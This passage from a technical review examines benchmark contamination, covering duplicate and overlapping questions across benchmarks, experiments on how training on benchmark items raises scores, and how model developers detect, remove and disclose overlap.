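The filter shrank the benchmarks by 48% on average. Gupta and colleagues then measured how well the accuracy of 29 models matched their Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from human votes. The table also shows the result of removing the same number of questions at random.

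| Benchmark | Total removed | Flagged as similar | Correlation, original | Correlation, filtered | Correlation, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 68.9% | 12.6% | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 43.0% | 3.3% | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| CommonsenseQA | 34.3% | 8.9% | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

The correlation clearly improved only for ARC. It rose by about 0.01 for MMLU, which is too small to mean much with 29 models, and fell slightly for CommonsenseQA. The gain for ARC can't be credited to removing duplicates, because the correlation was measured with all the filters applied together and 64% of ARC's questions were classed as easy. A fair test would apply only the similarity filter and compare the result with randomly removing the same number of questions.

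The rankings themselves hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was between 0.95 and 0.98. This is weak evidence that duplicates are harmless, because rankings can stay nearly the same even when far more questions are removed. *DualEval* (2026) found that the most informative 10% of questions reproduced the full ranking with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. Removing duplicates could leave a ranking nearly unchanged simply because the remaining questions are enough to rank the models.

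A ranking that is stable over a wide range of models may not hold for two models with nearly equal scores. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found that accounting for correlations between questions can change model rankings on major benchmarks. They attribute these correlations partly to questions with similar meanings and partly to weaknesses that many models share. Duplicates are therefore most likely to affect close comparisons, where the clustered error bar is also most useful.

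Removing many questions can change what a benchmark tests. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, says that a revised set of questions needs separate validation. Deleting exact copies is easier to justify because it removes no distinct question. To keep new scores comparable with old ones, evaluators can leave the benchmark as it is and publish a second score that excludes the duplicates.

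### Shared questions and shared skills

*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two kinds of redundancy among the questions in a benchmark. "Text redundancy" measures how similar the questions' wording is, and "ranking redundancy" measures how closely models' results on them agree. Deduplication removes only text redundancy.

*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* found that two benchmarks can rank models similarly even when their question texts are not very similar. It compared 32 models on 89 benchmarks, counting MMLU subjects such as history and chemistry as separate benchmarks. The similarity between benchmarks' question texts was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, whether or not the benchmarks belonged to the same category. The rank correlations between benchmarks, based on the models' scores, were almost all high, at around 0.8 within families such as MMLU.

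Some of this agreement has little to do with the subject. Model rankings on MMLU's history questions were closer to those on its chemistry questions than to those on another history benchmark. Rankings also agreed more closely between benchmarks with the same format, such as true-or-false questions. Possible explanations in the study include shared skills, such as reading and following instructions, and training data that contain questions from a whole family of benchmarks. The study can't separate the effects of these explanations.

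The study also proposes a third measure, a benchmark's "signature". This is a set of words from ordinary web text, chosen because models' accuracy in predicting them also predicts the models' benchmark scores. Signatures separated the benchmarks better, with an average correlation of 0.285 between benchmarks of the same type and 0.105 between benchmarks of different types. However, the words were chosen from billions using only 32 models, so many could easily match by chance, although the study reports that its method also works on models left out of the fitting.

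These high correlations describe real differences between models, since a model that is better at one task is usually better at others. The correlations of 0.01 to 0.07 from shared questions describe chance variation in a single model's scores. Removing every shared question would reduce those to zero but leave the high correlations almost unchanged.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate how many separate abilities a set of scores measures. They break the differences between models into independent components and calculate the "effective dimensionality":

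ED = 1 / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the share of the variation that belongs to component i. Six equally important components would give an ED of 6, and a single component would give 1. Sha and Zhao applied this measure to 4,576 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. The largest component accounts for 75.6% of the variation, and the ED is only 1.7. Scores on two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a correlation of 0.96, so the average counts nearly the same ranking twice.

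The correlation between MATH and MuSR scores depends on which models are compared. It is about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the positive correlation to model size, since larger models tend to do better on both.

Whether a second benchmark adds independent evidence depends on the claim. If the claim is that one model is better at algebra, a second algebra benchmark with new questions is a real replication, even if its rankings closely match the first's. But two algebra benchmarks give algebra too much influence when the claim is that the model is better in general. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found this problem in a set of 12 benchmarks that included two tests of pointing and one of spatial reasoning about video, so an equally weighted average counted pointing twice as much as spatial reasoning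 about video.

In simulations, Lin and Lin held the total weight of each ability fixed and added either copies of existing scores or new, independent measurements. The copies didn't change the error in the models' estimated abilities, but the new measurements reduced it. This suggests that a leaderboard meant to cover many abilities could keep both algebra benchmarks and give them the combined weight of one.

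## Can training on one benchmark raise the score on another?

Training a model on benchmark A can raise its score on benchmark B in two ways. If the two share items, the model may recall the answers. It may also have had practice at a kind of problem that both benchmarks contain. Recall helps only with the shared items, whereas practice can help with all of B:

gain on B = s × G(shared) + (1 − s) × G(other)

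Here s is the share of B's items that have a copy in A, G(shared) is the gain in accuracy on those items, and G(other) is the gain on the rest. If the model improves only by recalling items it trained on, G(other) is zero. Training on MMLU could then affect at most 36% of SeaEval's items, and training on MATH at most 0.6% of MMLU's.

### Accuracy after 4 to 144 copies

Bordt and colleagues measured the recall part by planting benchmark questions in pretraining data, the text a model first learns from. They set aside 10,000 questions from their pool of seven benchmarks that no model would see. They inserted the rest at random positions in the training text, each with its correct answer, and varied the number of copies. The models had up to 1.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

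The amount of other training text also matters. The table gives accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla scaling law.

| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22% | 48.14% | 56.92% | 80.70% | 96.45% |
| 350 million | 44.72% | 55.69% | 69.90% | 89.20% | 95.50% |
| 774 million | 49.16% | 64.76% | 81.30% | 92.95% | 96.05% |
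| 1.6 billion | 52.06% | 67.61% | 82.32% | 91.85% | 95.40% |

Four copies of the questions raised the largest model's accuracy by more than 15 points, although they were a tiny part of the training data. For the 774-million-parameter model, one copy of 10,000 questions is about 0.003% of the training tokens.

Copies of benchmark questions in the training data raise scores more for larger models and less as the total amount of training data grows. When Bordt and colleagues trained every model on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of each question added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. When they trained the smallest model on more data, the effect of 12 copies fell from 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount to nothing measurable at 15 times that amount.

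### Why the duplicates had to go first

The experiment compares planted questions with unseen ones, so it fails if the two groups share items. If one PIQA question about closing a cabinet is in the training data 144 times and its near-duplicate is among the "unseen" questions, the model may get both right. That would raise the unseen score and make the measured effect of contamination too small, which is why Bordt and colleagues filtered their pool so heavily. Training on one benchmark can raise the score on another in the same way.

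To check the filter, they compared a clean model with one that had seen its planted questions often enough to answer over 97% of them correctly. On 10,000 questions that neither model had seen, the contaminated model scored 42.2% and the clean one 41.9%. Assuming the two scores are independent, the true difference is probably between −1.1 and 1.7 points. If contamination raised accuracy on leftover duplicates by 55 points, from 42% to 97%, duplicates could make up at most about 3% of the unseen questions.

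The model had learned the answers to thousands of questions from the same seven benchmarks, but this hardly helped it answer the other questions. Its scores match those of the 124-million-parameter model, though, and a larger model might have learned more from the same questions. Bordt and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with the duplicates left in, so their result doesn't show how much the duplicates would have raised the score on unseen questions.

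### Forgetting

Training on more data weakens the effect of contamination because models forget. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions into the smallest model's training data only between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then continued training on fresh text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, every number of copies they tested still raised the score. After 12.5 billion, none did, not even 144 copies. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using fresh text, some of the effect remained.

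The effect also depended on when the copies appeared in training. It was smallest for questions that appeared mostly early, larger for those concentrated near the end, and largest for those spread evenly throughout.

The researchers also tested a larger model, a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an earlier open model from Ai2. They showed it four copies of every question in HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and PIQA, and its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then continued ordinary training for 13% of the remaining training time, which removed 87% of the gain. WinoGrande and ARC-Easy scores were no longer distinguishable from the clean model's, while HellaSwag and PIQA scores were still about 2 points higher. The 7B model needed about 5.9 times as many tokens as OLMo-1B to forget as much, which is also the ratio of their sizes.

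Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. If γ is the learning rate (the size of each update) and λ is the strength of the decay, then each step multiplies the existing parameters by 1 − γλ. The fraction of an old update that survives from step t₁ to step t₂ is therefore:

w = (1 − γλ) × (1 − γλ) × … for every step from t₁ + 1 to t₂

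With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update survives 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula implies. Using it as a rough guide, Bordt and colleagues estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, the data from the first 10%. Updates near the end decay less because few steps remain and the learning rate is usually low by then.

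Models do not fully forget benchmark questions when copies keep appearing during training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, with copies spread throughout. Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19 points.

### From ARC-Easy to ARC-Challenge

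Bordt and Pawelczyk also tested directly whether training on one benchmark raises scores on others. They continued training a partly trained model for a few steps, with about 1% of the data replaced by the correct answers to one benchmark from a standard set of ten. They then scored the model on all ten, and repeated the process for each benchmark.

Training on ARC-Easy raised the score on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. Several other pairs showed significant gains too. Training on all ten benchmarks at once raised scores more, on average, than training on each one alone, as one would expect if the benchmarks help one another.

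Bordt and Pawelczyk conjecture that the gains come from shared questions. For ARC, this would take a lot of sharing. One of their similar models scores about 42% on ARC-Challenge. If training on ARC-Easy raised accuracy on the shared questions to 100% and did nothing for the rest, about 11% of ARC-Challenge questions (6.2/58) would need a closely related question in ARC-Easy. That is possible, since both sets come from one collection of school science questions, split by difficulty. But the model could also have learned facts that different questions rely on, or become better at choosing among answers to science questions. Scoring the matched and unmatched questions separately would show how much each group contributes to the gain.

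The test also measures the effect right after concentrated training on one benchmark, before later training could make the model forget it. It shows that training on one benchmark can raise the score on another, but the gain in a finished model could be much smaller.

### Recalling a solution or solving a problem

Changing the questions can help distinguish recall from practice. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models had to write out a solution to each problem. Up to ten copies barely changed accuracy, but around 100 copies raised it close to its maximum.

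They then reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04% at every dose of contamination they report, no better than without it. The models had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

This doesn't rule out practice effects in larger models. Models this small can't solve competition mathematics at all, so they had little ability for practice to improve. But Yang and colleagues greatly improved a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on original questions by training it on reworded versions of them. The amount of test data also differs from that in an ordinary leak. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training data and a fifth of the smallest model's.

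Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training can make models better at predicting the text of maths solutions while they lose the solutions they had memorised. They trained some of the models further on MATH's training split, whose problems are mostly different from the test problems. They then measured the loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solutions. The extra training lowered the loss on the test set for models with fewer than ten copies of that set in their pretraining data, but raised it for models with more than ten. On problems with changed numbers, the loss fell in 14 of 17 cases.

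Recall also depends on how randomly the model chooses each token. With more randomness, heavily contaminated models made mistakes partway through their memorised solutions, and their accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40. Less contaminated models started with much lower accuracy and lost about half of it. The drop was largest for long solutions, which gave the models more chances to make a mistake.

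### Training on half a benchmark

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach a pretrained model to follow instructions or reason step by step. Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the 7B version of Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of the items in one half, with worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model from Anthropic. They tested each fine-tuned model on both halves, and on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement extended beyond the benchmark used for training.

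| Training items | Before | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, same logic in altered stories | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
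| MBPP, reworded tasks and new solutions | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

When a model trains on half of a benchmark, a gain on the other half can't come from answers memorized in that training, unless the halves share duplicates. On MuSR, the two halves improved equally, by about 21 points, so practice with the type of question explains nearly all of the gain. That is plausible because MuSR's murder mysteries are all built the same way. A program lays out the evidence against two suspects, and a language model turns it into a story. A model that learns to extract the evidence from one story can do the same with others.

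Training on exact copies of MBPP tasks added 16.6 points on the trained half of the benchmark but only 2.4 on the other half. Semantic duplicates added less on the trained half but 7.2 points on the other, probably because a model learns more from five different versions of a task than from five identical ones.

ZebraLogic's results are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on paraphrased puzzles barely raised accuracy, and fine-tuning on puzzles that combined paraphrasing with shuffled clues and new categories lowered it by more than 8 points on both halves. Fine-tuning on similar puzzles that weren't duplicates lowered it to 22.9%. Additional training can evidently lower accuracy on this benchmark, so comparing duplicates with similar texts doesn't isolate the effect of duplication.

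Olmo 3's earlier training data also contained much of the material, including semantic duplicates of every MBPP test item. The data for its last stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic. Many "unseen" puzzles were therefore absent only from the new fine-tuning data. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

The leak is an example of late exposure. The published ZebraLogic score for Olmo 3 rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the increase to the copies. But the score had risen by 10.4 points in the previous stage, where they found no copies, so at least some of the later increase could be ordinary improvement.

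### From MBPP to HumanEval

Training on semantic duplicates of half of MBPP raised accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, from 55.3% to 67.0% (last row of the table). After training on exact copies, accuracy was 49.2%, but HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so the drop could easily be chance.

By the same calculation, the 11.7-point rise is about 2.2 standard errors. It is unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is not overwhelming, especially since Spiesberger and colleagues tried several training sets and three related benchmarks. If shared tasks had caused the rise, training on exact copies of MBPP should have raised the score too. Practice on good exercises is a better explanation. Claude wrote the new solutions, and each had to pass the tests, differ from earlier solutions and include a comment above each important line. Equally good exercises unrelated to MBPP might have raised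 the HumanEval score just as much.

The other two related benchmarks are weak tests. TrueDetective, which is paired with MuSR, is so hard that Olmo 3 scores 28%, compared with 24% for random guessing. A model could get better at solving mysteries without its score changing. ARC-Challenge, which is paired with ZebraLogic, contains science questions rather than logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They conclude that the gains mostly stay within a benchmark, which they call "shallow generalization", but these weak tests provide little evidence for that, and the HumanEval result is an exception.

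### A more realistic dose

Fine-tuning only on duplicates is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary instruction examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR items. They compared this contaminated run with a clean one, using the base versions of Olmo 3 and two Alibaba models. The table gives the contaminated run's advantage in percentage points after ten epochs, or passes through the data.

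| Model | Items with duplicates | Other MuSR items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The gains on the other items are statistically significant for all three models. However, Olmo 3 showed no gain on them after five epochs, and part of the later gap appeared because the clean model fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Exact copies gave Olmo 3 almost no advantage on the other items, but they gave the Qwen models about as much advantage as semantic duplicates did.

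The amount of contamination is realistic only in its rate per item. Spiesberger and colleagues found about four duplicates per MBPP item in every 10,000 texts, and applied that rate to MuSR, for which they had found no duplicates. A single training text may duplicate several of MBPP's basic exercises, but MuSR stories don't overlap like that, so giving 125 items four duplicates each made murder mysteries 5% of the training set. Over ten epochs, the model was trained on duplicates of each mystery 40 times. The result applies best to a developer who includes a whole benchmark-like dataset in fine-tuning, and less well to scattered leaks.

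### Removing the overlap and scoring again

*FlexiSLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers spoken questions aloud. Its training prompts include questions from TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering dataset. One of the model's tests, SD-QA, consists of TyDi QA questions read aloud in different accents. Of SD-QA's 553 test questions, 201 (36%) appeared in the training prompts, as did 60 of the 300 questions (20%) in another test, Llama Questions. In each of the other six tests, at most 1.5% of the questions did.

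Li and colleagues checked a case close to the one in the formula at the start, where A is in the training data and B contains A's questions. They removed the exact matches from the tests and rescored 12 model configurations. FlexiSLM's overall score fell from 67.2 to 65.9, and all 12 configurations kept their places in the overall ranking.

On SD-QA, the change was much larger:

| Model | SD-QA, all questions | Without exact matches |
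|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 62 | 56 |
| FlexiSLM, standard setting | 60 | 50 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 54 | 49 |
| FlexiSLM, 5 Hz setting | 53 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52 | 49 |

FlexiSLM's standard setting was 8 points ahead of Qwen2.5-Omni on the full test and 1 point ahead on the remaining questions. These scores imply that FlexiSLM answered about 78% of the removed questions correctly and Qwen2.5-Omni about 57%. The 5 Hz setting, which uses fewer audio tokens per second, was 1 point ahead of Qwen2.5-Omni on the full test and 4 points behind on the remaining questions. The overall ranking stayed the same because it is based on the average of eight tests, so a 10-point fall on one test lowers the average by only 1.25 points.

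Some of the fall is unrelated to training, because the removed questions include easy ones, such as which language Chechens speak. The six models from other developers also lost 2 to 6 points, about 4 on average. Training on the questions could therefore account for roughly 6 of the 10 points FlexiSLM lost, or more if the other models also trained on TyDi QA.

In *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) cleaned the training data instead of the tests. Like Yang and colleagues, they used embeddings and a language-model judge to find training questions that paraphrased test questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four science datasets before and after removing the matches, and averaged its scores on 14 benchmarks.

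| Training set | Questions removed | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCP-116K | 7% | 55.31 | 53.68 |
| Nemotron-Science | 23% | 56.60 | 56.15 |
| TextbookReasoning | 11% | 58.57 | 58.33 |
| NaturalReasoning | 6% | 57.13 | 57.44 |

Fan and colleagues interpret the three declines as evidence of contamination. But removing questions also makes a training set smaller, which can lower scores by itself. They also discarded questions at random from three of the cleaned sets, which helps to separate the two effects. Discarding 54% of TextbookReasoning lowered the score by 2.15 points, so losing 11% could easily account for its decline of 0.24. Discarding about 60% of Nemotron-Science lowered the score by only 0.11 points, so its decline of 0.45 is harder to attribute to size. The random test didn't include SCP-116K, which had the largest decline. Differences of a few tenths of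 a point could also be chance variation between training runs.

Even if the score falls because the paraphrases were removed, the model had not necessarily been recalling answers. A judge that removes training questions that closely resemble test questions also removes the most relevant practice.

### Early exposure and late exposure

The studies cover very different stages of training and doses:

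| Study | When the model saw the items | Dose | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues, 1.6B model | Throughout pretraining, Chinchilla amount | 4 exact copies | +15.6 points on the copied items |
| Bordt and colleagues, 124M model | Early in pretraining | Up to 144 exact copies | None after 12.5 billion fresh tokens |
| Bordt and colleagues, OLMo-7B | Partway through pretraining | 4 exact copies | +17 points, of which about 2 remained |
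| Bordt and Pawelczyk, ARC | A few steps of continued pretraining | About 1% of the data | +6.2 points on the other benchmark |
| Spiesberger and colleagues, mixed data | Fine-tuning | 4 semantic duplicates per item, ten epochs | +10 to 11 points on items without duplicates |
| Li and colleagues, SD-QA | Fine-tuning | 36% of test questions in the training data | Perhaps 6 points on the whole test |

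The pretraining results are more reassuring than the fine-tuning results, but the two are compatible because the effect of exposure depends largely on how much fresh data follows it. Developers now pretrain on trillions of tokens, which can erase the effect of a few stray copies. Little fresh data usually follows fine-tuning, so the effect is more likely to remain.

Late exposure seems more relevant to overlap between benchmarks. A web page with a few MMLU questions may turn up anywhere in pretraining, but developers tend to add question-and-answer datasets deliberately, in the later stages, and to repeat them. The TyDi QA questions reached FlexiSLM this way. The forgetting experiments give little reason to expect that a model will forget such questions, because they covered only exact copies in pretraining and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Larger models memorise from fewer copies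 and are better at using reworded ones.

The size of the effect still depends on s. Most pairs of benchmarks share few or no exact questions, so recall can barely change their scores even if a model remembers every shared answer. Gains from practice don't depend on shared questions, and practice accounts for the largest gains on items the models hadn't seen. Searching for duplicates can find items a model might recall, but it can't measure how much practice the training data provided.

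## What do model developers and benchmark builders check and disclose?

Most model developers who describe a check say they searched their training data for runs of benchmark text. The two best-known rules are OpenAI's. Its GPT-3 rule (2020) counts a benchmark item and a training document as a match if they share 13 words in a row, while its GPT-4 rule (2023) requires 50 characters in a row. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the disclosed rules for nine models, from GPT-3 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers named compares wording, using n-grams of 10 to 20 words or tokens. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentions a check that compares meaning, and it doesn't name the method.

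Several reports from late 2026 are more specific. *Jais 3* (2026) covers a family of models built mainly for Arabic, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) covers two models from NVIDIA. *daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers models that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The table compares the rules in these reports with older ones. Dashes mark details that Spiesberger and colleagues' survey leaves out.

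| Model or dataset | What the search compares | Threshold | Data searched | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Runs of 13 words | One shared run | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Runs of 50 characters | One shared run | – | – |
| Qwen, Qwen2.5-Math | 13-grams | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10-grams | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact text, substrings, 20-grams | – | – | – |
| OpenThoughts | Whole questions; runs of 13 tokens | Indel similarity of 75%, or one shared run | Fine-tuning | Discard the question |
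| Beam | Character 7-grams; runs of 13 tokens | Jaccard similarity of 0.80; 30% of an item's runs | Late training; pretraining | Remove the sample or document |
| *Olmo 3* | N-grams, weighted by rarity | Minimum overlap score | Midtraining, long-context training | Remove matches |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8-grams, weighted by rarity | Overlap score of 0.85 | Pretraining | Remove the whole document |
| *Jais 3* | N-grams, after merging Arabic spellings | Minimum overlap score, then review | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning | Remove matches that pass review |
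| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | N-grams and embeddings, then a language-model judge | "Severe" contamination | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Remove the sample |
| Zhu and colleagues | Normalised problem statements | Exact match above a minimum length | Midtraining | Remove the whole example |

The survey is only a rough guide to the older rules. It gives the length of an n-gram but not how many must match, so "20-grams" could mean that a single shared 20-gram is enough or that a large share of them must match. It lists 13-grams for Olmo 3, whereas *K2-Horizon* gives five tokens as the default for the same tool, Decon. It also lists only exact matching for Llama 3, although Zhang and colleagues cite Meta's report on Llama 3.1 as an example of n-gram matching.

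### Exact runs and partial overlap

The GPT-3 and GPT-4 rules look for one unbroken run of shared text, however different the rest is. They don't score how alike two texts are, so they aren't fuzzy matching in the strict sense. Changing "does it need" to "will it need" in the ferry question leaves 48 unchanged characters before the edit and 21 after it, ignoring punctuation. The GPT-4 rule would narrowly miss this copy because neither run is long enough.

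The rules for OpenThoughts, Beam, Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon are at least partly fuzzy, because they set a threshold on a score. But they catch edited questions only when the questions are fairly long. Changing one word in the middle of a question breaks eight 8-grams. If every 8-gram had the same weight and every word were one token, a question would need at least 61 words to reach K2-Horizon's threshold of 0.85 after that change. The edited ferry question would score only 0.33. About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches that K2-Horizon's developers removed scored 0.95 or more, so most were close copies.

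With Decon's default weights, a document that copies only the question from a question-and-answer item scores at most 0.75, which is too low for K2-Horizon's rule to remove it. Some definitions of contamination don't cover such copies.

NVIDIA's pipeline for Nemotron 3.5 uses n-grams and embeddings only to shortlist pairs. A language model then sorts each pair into one of six categories: direct copy, paraphrase, leaked answer, leaked method, similar style or no contamination. It also rates the severity, and the developers remove a training sample only if the model rates the contamination as severe.

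*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also reports a test of this judge, which few developers do for their filters. NVIDIA paraphrased, translated, cropped or otherwise altered items from two benchmarks to make over 10,000 new versions, then mixed them with a similar number of different problems from the same fields. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered items from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It wrongly flagged only one of the different problems. In the real training data, it flagged about 3% of the shortlisted pairs. Even if it wrongly flagged one pair in 1,000, about ten times the rate in the test, about 97% of its flags would be correct.

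### Rates that are hard to compare

Developers often report the share of training data they removed. That share can be tiny even when much of a benchmark has leaked, because benchmarks are so small compared with the training data.

| Search | Share of training data affected | Share of benchmark items affected |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 30 benchmarks | 0.09% of samples | 6.0% |
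| Zhu and colleagues, theorem-proving benchmarks | 0.034% of tokens | 1.36% |
| Spiesberger and colleagues, ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data | About 0.3% of prompts | At least 49.5% |

The 0.3% assumes that each of at least 495 puzzles appears once in a dataset of 169,000 prompts. Publishing only that figure would make a serious leak look negligible. The share of benchmark items that leaked is more useful to someone reading a score, and developers should report it separately for each benchmark. Zhu and colleagues' 1.36% is an average over several benchmarks, but the rate for miniF2F, a set of olympiad problems, was 6.56% (16 of 244).

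### Which benchmarks and which training stages

K2-Horizon's developers compared their data with 208 benchmarks but removed matches for only 18, which they describe as the ones they report results on. The 18 exclude Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-bench Verified, although *K2-Horizon* discusses results on both. The developers probably meant the benchmarks they used for the base models, before post-training. Their table of matches covers only the 18, so it doesn't show how many matches with other benchmarks they left in. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, account for 84.6% of the matches they removed.

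Because benchmarks share questions and a filter matches text rather than benchmark names, filtering against the chosen 18 can also remove questions that belong to other benchmarks. Removing MMLU's questions also removes the 100 or so that SeaEval shares with it, even if they entered the training data as part of SeaEval, but SeaEval's other 175 questions would stay. For ARC and GSM8K, the developers counted only matches with the test splits, so an ARC-Easy training question that rewords an ARC-Challenge test question would probably stay in the training data too.

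For Olmo 3, Ai2 used a wider list of items, covering every split of every benchmark in its evaluation suite, because it sometimes tests models on training splits to get more items. It filtered only the data for midtraining, the stage after the main pretraining, and for long-context training, which used the same pools of data. *Olmo 3* justifies this limit with earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

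The ZebraLogic copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, which comes after midtraining, so even a perfect filter on the midtraining data would have missed them. Spiesberger and colleagues found puzzles together with their solutions, at a rate of 70% or more for the harder puzzles, those with grids of 4×4 or larger. Normalising the prompts and comparing their hashes with those of the test puzzles would have been enough to find these copies. NVIDIA's search did cover reinforcement learning data, which accounted for 5,878 of the 20,671 samples removed.

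### Human review

Jais 3 shows why a developer may not want to delete every match. Its developers merged different spellings of the same Arabic words, for example by dropping the optional vowel marks, and then ran Decon. The search matched verses from the Quran, hadith (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did) and standard instructions, which occur in thousands of documents as well as in benchmarks. One of these items matched 11,485 documents. The developers reviewed the matches, excluded these, and then removed 3,272 samples from the fine-tuning data. The highest rate was 1.45%, in a poetry dataset.

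Zhu and colleagues accept only exact matches automatically and send approximate ones to human review. For problems in Lean, their program deletes comments and proofs, replaces the theorem's name with a neutral one, and looks for an identical statement. It accepts a match automatically only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, because short statements are often generic. For problems in ordinary language, the complete statement must match exactly and have at least 12 content tokens.

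The exact-match rule protects good training data and keeps the automatic part easy to reproduce, but it makes the published rate a minimum. The 29 overlapping problems that Zhu and colleagues report don't include approximate matches, such as the same theorem with its assumptions in a different order. Publishing the number of approximate matches, and how many of them reviewers confirmed, would show how much the rule missed.

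### What benchmark builders can do

Builders can run the same kind of search before they release a benchmark. For the Taiwanese and surgical benchmarks described earlier, they compared the new questions with older sets and dropped the matches. This prevents overlap with existing benchmarks, but later ones can still copy the questions.

Zhang and colleagues discuss three other precautions. A builder can put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, in the benchmark's files so that developers can recognise the files and exclude them from training data. This fails if someone copies a question into another benchmark without the string. Keeping the test set private makes training on it much less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for duplicates or mistakes. Writing questions about recent events works until developers train new models on more recent data,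 and replacing the questions regularly makes it harder to compare scores over time.

### A public monitor

Builders can also check whether their questions have reached the web. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists the share of "dirty" items for 24 benchmarks in eight large text collections, and anyone can submit another benchmark. An item is dirty if at least 80% of its 50-character strings occur somewhere in the collection. The test allows partial overlap, but each string must match exactly, so even a difference in capitalisation prevents a match.

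The rates can change abruptly from one web crawl to the next:

| Benchmark | Crawl 2025-18 | Crawl 2025-21 | Crawl 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| MGSM | 0.8% | 72.8% | 6.0% |
| MMLU | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |

One page that quotes the whole test set is enough to make a benchmark dirty, so a sudden jump may not mean that many sites have copied it. GSM8K and MGSM probably rise and fall together because MGSM's problems come from GSM8K, so the same page can contaminate both. *Infini-gram mini* also traces some GSM8K matches to other benchmarks or quizzes that reused GSM8K's questions.

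The monitor checks text collections, which may differ from a model's training data because a developer may filter a crawl or use only part of it. A dirty item's question may also appear without the correct answer, as a language-model judge found for 30.2% of dirty items in one early-2025 crawl. For reading-comprehension benchmarks, the monitor searches for the passage, so SQuAD's rate of 40.1% in one collection mostly shows that the collection contains the Wikipedia text. The most recent crawl the monitor lists dates from mid-2025, which limits its use for models trained since then.

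### Should developers publish the overlap?

Zhang and colleagues argue that any developer who reports a score on a public benchmark should also publish the model's training data or the amount of overlap between that data and the benchmark. They compare this to reporting a confidence interval with a statistical estimate, because readers need the information to interpret the result. Usually, only the developer can provide it. Outsiders can test whether a model completes a benchmark question from memory, but these tests depend on assumptions about how the model was trained, and a developer can train a model not to reveal what it has memorised.

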